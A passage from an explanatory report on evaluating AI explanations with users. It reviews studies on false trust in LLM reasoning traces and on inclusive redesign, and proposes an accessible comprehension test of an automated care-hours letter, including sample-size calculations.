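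The real share is almost certainly higher, because the search phrases didn't include "user study", which is what many researchers call such a test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 suitable user studies in healthcare alone, after excluding many others for reasons such as simulated AI or missing details. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, a fifth of which had tested their methods on users. But they point out that even if their own count were ten times too low, 93% of papers would still have no such test.

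Many of the tests they did find were weak. Some asked people only whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the method's explanation with an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part.

A paper that reports better "understanding" may not have measured comprehension. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most healthcare studies focused on understanding, trust and performance, but researchers defined these terms in different ways. Readers therefore have to check which questions participants answered. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment with 316 people on explanations of credit decisions, sets a good example by reporting comprehension accuracy separately from how easy people found the explanations.

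### Which explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Reliance matters most when people can't check an answer for themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) created this situation by giving problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam to people who had finished secondary school. Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to accept each answer. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

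The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by another model. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

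false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

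The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided version helps them tell right from wrong. People who saw the traces made correct judgements as often as those who saw both sides. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted far more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. People who saw the summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw only the answer. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, and it increased their acceptance of right answers by much more. The claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust is also doubtful, because the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust.

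People did accept the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided version. That advantage would matter for a medicine dose, where wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly doubting one, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages imply that the analysis included 24 people each in the two-sided and answer-only groups, and that each group accepted 110 answers. Of these, 45 were wrong in the two-sided group and 52 in the answer-only group. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. A rough calculation, which generously treats every judgement as independent, gives a range from 19 percentage points less false trust with two-sided arguments to 7 points more.

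The results for people who said they couldn't solve a problem are the most relevant to lay readers. These people judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace, 56.7% with both sides and 46.7% with the answer alone. False trust was also lowest with the trace, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% with both sides. These results give no reason to prefer the two-sided version for these readers, but they don't establish that traces are better, because the groups are even smaller here.

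How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to how well they judged the AI's answers. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, yet they judged answers slightly better with the trace. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time.

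False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. If the AI had been wrong on one problem in ten instead of half, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been about 7% with both sides and 9% with the answer alone. Anyone who reports false trust should therefore also report how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

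### A redesign that taught people more and misled them

An explanation can also improve one kind of comprehension and harm another. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) tested a redesign with 69 people who had never taken an AI course. The AI played a larger version of noughts and crosses, and a set of charts showed how it scored each possible move.

The team that built the system had revised it with GenderMag, an inclusive-design method in which designers go through each screen as an invented user and ask whether that user would know what to do next. The team chose Abi, who is cautious with new technology, has little confidence with computers and likes to gather all the information before acting. Among other changes, the revised version showed the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing for each move, and listed the AI's five best options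 for its previous move.

Thirty-four participants used the original version and 35 used the revised one. They watched three games, predicted the AI's moves, and described its behavior and flaws. The researchers gave points for correct ideas, such as noticing that the AI ignored its opponent's moves, and took points away for wrong ones. The average score was 129 with the revised version and 109 with the original. But participants who used the revised version were slightly worse at predicting the AI's next move, with an average error of 0.126 against 0.113.

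The list of five best moves probably caused some of these errors, because it described the previous turn and people used it to predict the next one. Before one move, the opponent had changed the game so much that the AI's next choice wasn't on the list. With the revised version, 8 of 35 people predicted that move, compared with 20 of 34 with the original. Ana's letter could go out of date in a similar way if the operator changes the tool's weights in April. "27 hours" may then no longer be true, so the letter should include an expiry date for that figure.

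Hamid and colleagues call the improvement in scores significant and the increase in prediction errors only marginally significant. But they used a one-sided test for the scores (p = 0.049), which can detect only an improvement, and a two-sided test for the errors (p = 0.089). A two-sided test of the scores would give about 0.10, so the evidence that scores improved is no stronger than the evidence that errors increased. The scoring also counted an idea every time someone mentioned it, which favours people who write more.

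"Inclusive" in this study refers to differences in how people solve problems, which are statistically linked to gender. The researchers didn't recruit people for having a disability, so the study can't show whether such a redesign would help disabled readers.

### A test of Ana's letter

The operator should test the letter on people who could receive one like it and who didn't help write it. The test can use an invented applicant, Ana, so that real people's records are protected and nobody is denied the reasons for their own care.

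1. Randomly give each person either the full letter or a version with only the result, the deadline and Sam's number.
2. Give everyone the same short description of Ana's life: "Ana's sister helps her put on her clothes every morning. They live together. Ana has seizures at night."
3. Ask people to rate how well they understand why Ana gets 22 hours.
4. Ask, "Is anything in Ana's record wrong? What should she do?"
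5. Ask them to explain the letter as if they were talking to Ana.
6. Ask the comprehension questions.
7. Ask for the rating again, then go through the correct answers so that nobody leaves with a false belief.

The order matters because asking the questions about dressing first would give away the mistake that people are supposed to find in step 4.

The version without reasons shows how well people do without an explanation. Some will tell Ana to call Sam because 22 hours sounds low, and others will guess that help with dressing affects the result. If people who read the full letter do no better, its reasons aren't helping. With enough participants, the operator can add a third version with empty reasons, such as "The tool looked at your information and worked out your hours." If people rate these as highly as the real reasons, the operator will know not to rely much on ratings.

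Finding a mistake shows understanding only if people can also recognise a record without one. Everyone should therefore read a second letter, to an applicant called Ben whose record is correct, and half should read Ben's letter first. If 12 of 15 people find the mistake in Ana's record but 10 of 15 also report one in Ben's, the letters are making readers suspicious without helping them check.

Before scoring the explanations in step 5, the operator lists the four points to look for: Ana gets 22 hours, her record may be wrong about dressing, she should call Sam by 28 March, and a correction could bring her 27 hours. Each point counts once, even if someone repeats it. The scorer also records false statements, because a person can mention all four points and still say that the tool punished Ana for having seizures. Two people should score the answers without knowing who had which letter.

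| Question | Correct answer | What a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours will Ana get from 1 March? | 22 | The reader missed the result |
| If her record said that she needs help with dressing, how many hours would the tool give her? | 27 | "26" means that the reader added back the 4 hours from a chart or an old draft |
| How many hours would she get if she lived alone? | The letter doesn't say | The reader is drawing conclusions that the letter can't support |
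| Will she get 27 hours as soon as she calls Sam? | No, someone has to correct her record first | The reader took the 27 hours as a promise |

Readers of the full letter can copy the answer to the second question from the page. This is still worth testing, since Ana also has to find that sentence, and it allows a fair comparison with a chart that could lead people to answer 26. The third question is harder to answer by copying. Every question should offer "The letter doesn't say" as an option, because offering it in only one would give a clue to the answer.

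The operator also needs to know whether people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and usually an explanation, and then chose again. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

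Participants had little reason to read the explanation with the hidden instruction, because it came with the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But across the study, people's final choices were more accurate than their first ones (72.3% against 65.5%). A tester who looked only at accuracy could have credited this improvement to explanations that many people had barely glanced at. With Ana's letter, the tester can ask what it said about where she lives. This is fairer than a hidden instruction, which could confuse people who take text literally.

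### Including disabled participants

None of the experiments described so far in this section specifically recruited disabled people. A standard test can also underestimate what disabled people understand, for example when someone knows the answer but can't type it in time.

*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to measure how well people understand a text: multiple-choice questions, ratings of difficulty, the time people took to answer, and reading speed. The researchers tested German texts on 18 people with intellectual disabilities in Austria and 18 people without. Everyone read some texts in the original, some simplified by experts and some simplified by software. The multiple-choice questions were the most reliable measure for people with intellectual disabilities.

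Before the study, the researchers tested the app with three people from the same educational programme and then piloted the whole procedure with three others. The consent forms used simplified language, and the researchers paid all participants. People with intellectual disabilities came in groups of up to five, compared with up to twelve for the others, so that staff had time to help and slower readers didn't keep others waiting. Participants read the texts over three days, with breaks between them. The app showed one question at a time and kept the text on the screen, so people didn't have to answer from memory.

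Säuberli and colleagues' method for writing questions is also useful for checking an AI-written Easy Read letter. They wrote the questions from the original and expert versions without looking at the software's version. The software had left out the answers to 9 of the 48 questions, and the researchers removed those nine from their analysis so that "Information does not appear in the text" wouldn't count in the software's favour. An operator checking a letter should instead count every missing answer as a failure of the letter.

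Much of the rest is ordinary good practice that researchers have yet to test on AI explanations.

**Consent.** All the Austrian participants could legally sign for themselves, but local law may require a different procedure for other people. The tester should explain the study in the person's preferred format and ask them to say what they have agreed to. People who receive care from the operator may fear losing care hours if they refuse, so someone outside the care team should invite them and make clear that refusing won't affect their care.

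The test needs no time limit. Someone using a screen reader or a braille display may take several times as long as a sighted reader but understand just as much. A person whose concentration varies from day to day should be able to stop and finish later. For people with dementia, the tester could also phone a few days later and ask what Ana should do, because the real task includes remembering the deadline.

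People can answer by speaking, signing, typing, pointing at a picture or showing the tester the right line of the letter. The tester should avoid relying on yes-or-no questions, because some people say yes when they are unsure or want to please. A person with aphasia could choose from four cards that read "22 hours", "26 hours", "27 hours" and "The letter doesn't say". An explanation in sign language needs a scorer who signs, or the test will partly measure the interpreter's work.

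A supporter may read the letter aloud or explain a word but shouldn't suggest an answer. The tester notes what help each person had and reports results with and without help separately. If people succeed only with support, posting the letter isn't enough.

The operator should pay disabled participants at least as much as anyone else, including when they stop a session early, and cover travel and a supporter's time. It should also check that the payment won't reduce their benefits. A bonus for correct answers, like the one in Palod and colleagues' experiment, would pay less to the people for whom the letter works worst.

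The tester should say at the start that they are testing the letter and that mistakes show what the operator has to fix. This is especially important when people learn the right answers at the end, because being told "You got 2 out of 8" could further upset someone who is already distressed.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose three people test the letter and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were 63%, each person would have a 37% chance of succeeding, and all three would succeed about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). So a letter that fails most readers could still pass this test. In general, when nobody fails, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible is:

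highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of people)

This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that a higher failure rate would produce such a perfect result less than 5% of the time.

| People tested, with no failures | The true failure rate could still be | Chance of seeing at least one failure if 1 reader in 10 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% |
| 15 | 18% | 79% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% |

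Small tests are still good at finding serious problems. If half of all readers would say "26 hours", there is an 88% chance that at least one of three testers will say it, and the operator can then fix the sentence. The revised sentence needs new testers, because the first three have learned the answer. But if a few testers make no mistakes, that doesn't prove the explanation works.

The bound assumes that the testers are a random sample of future readers. In practice they are volunteers, often recruited through a disability organisation, and they probably read more easily and have more support than people who don't reply to invitations. The bound also applies only to the mixture of people tested. If the 15 testers are three blind people, three deaf signers, three people with intellectual disabilities, three with dementia and three with aphasia, the bound for each group separately is 63%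 rather than 18%.

Comparing two versions takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new letter raises success from 60% to 80%, the operator would need about 80 people for each version. Few organisations could find 160 people with intellectual disabilities. They can learn more from a smaller group by having each person read letters to several invented applicants, some in each version, as Säuberli and colleagues did with their texts. This reduces how much differences in reading ability affect the comparison.

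Once the operator starts sending letters, it can also check how many of the 12 people whose hours changed in the audit had already reported a mistake, and which format each had received. If few had reported one, the letters aren't helping people find errors, even if the letters did well in the test. Twelve cases are too few to compare formats, but each audit adds more.
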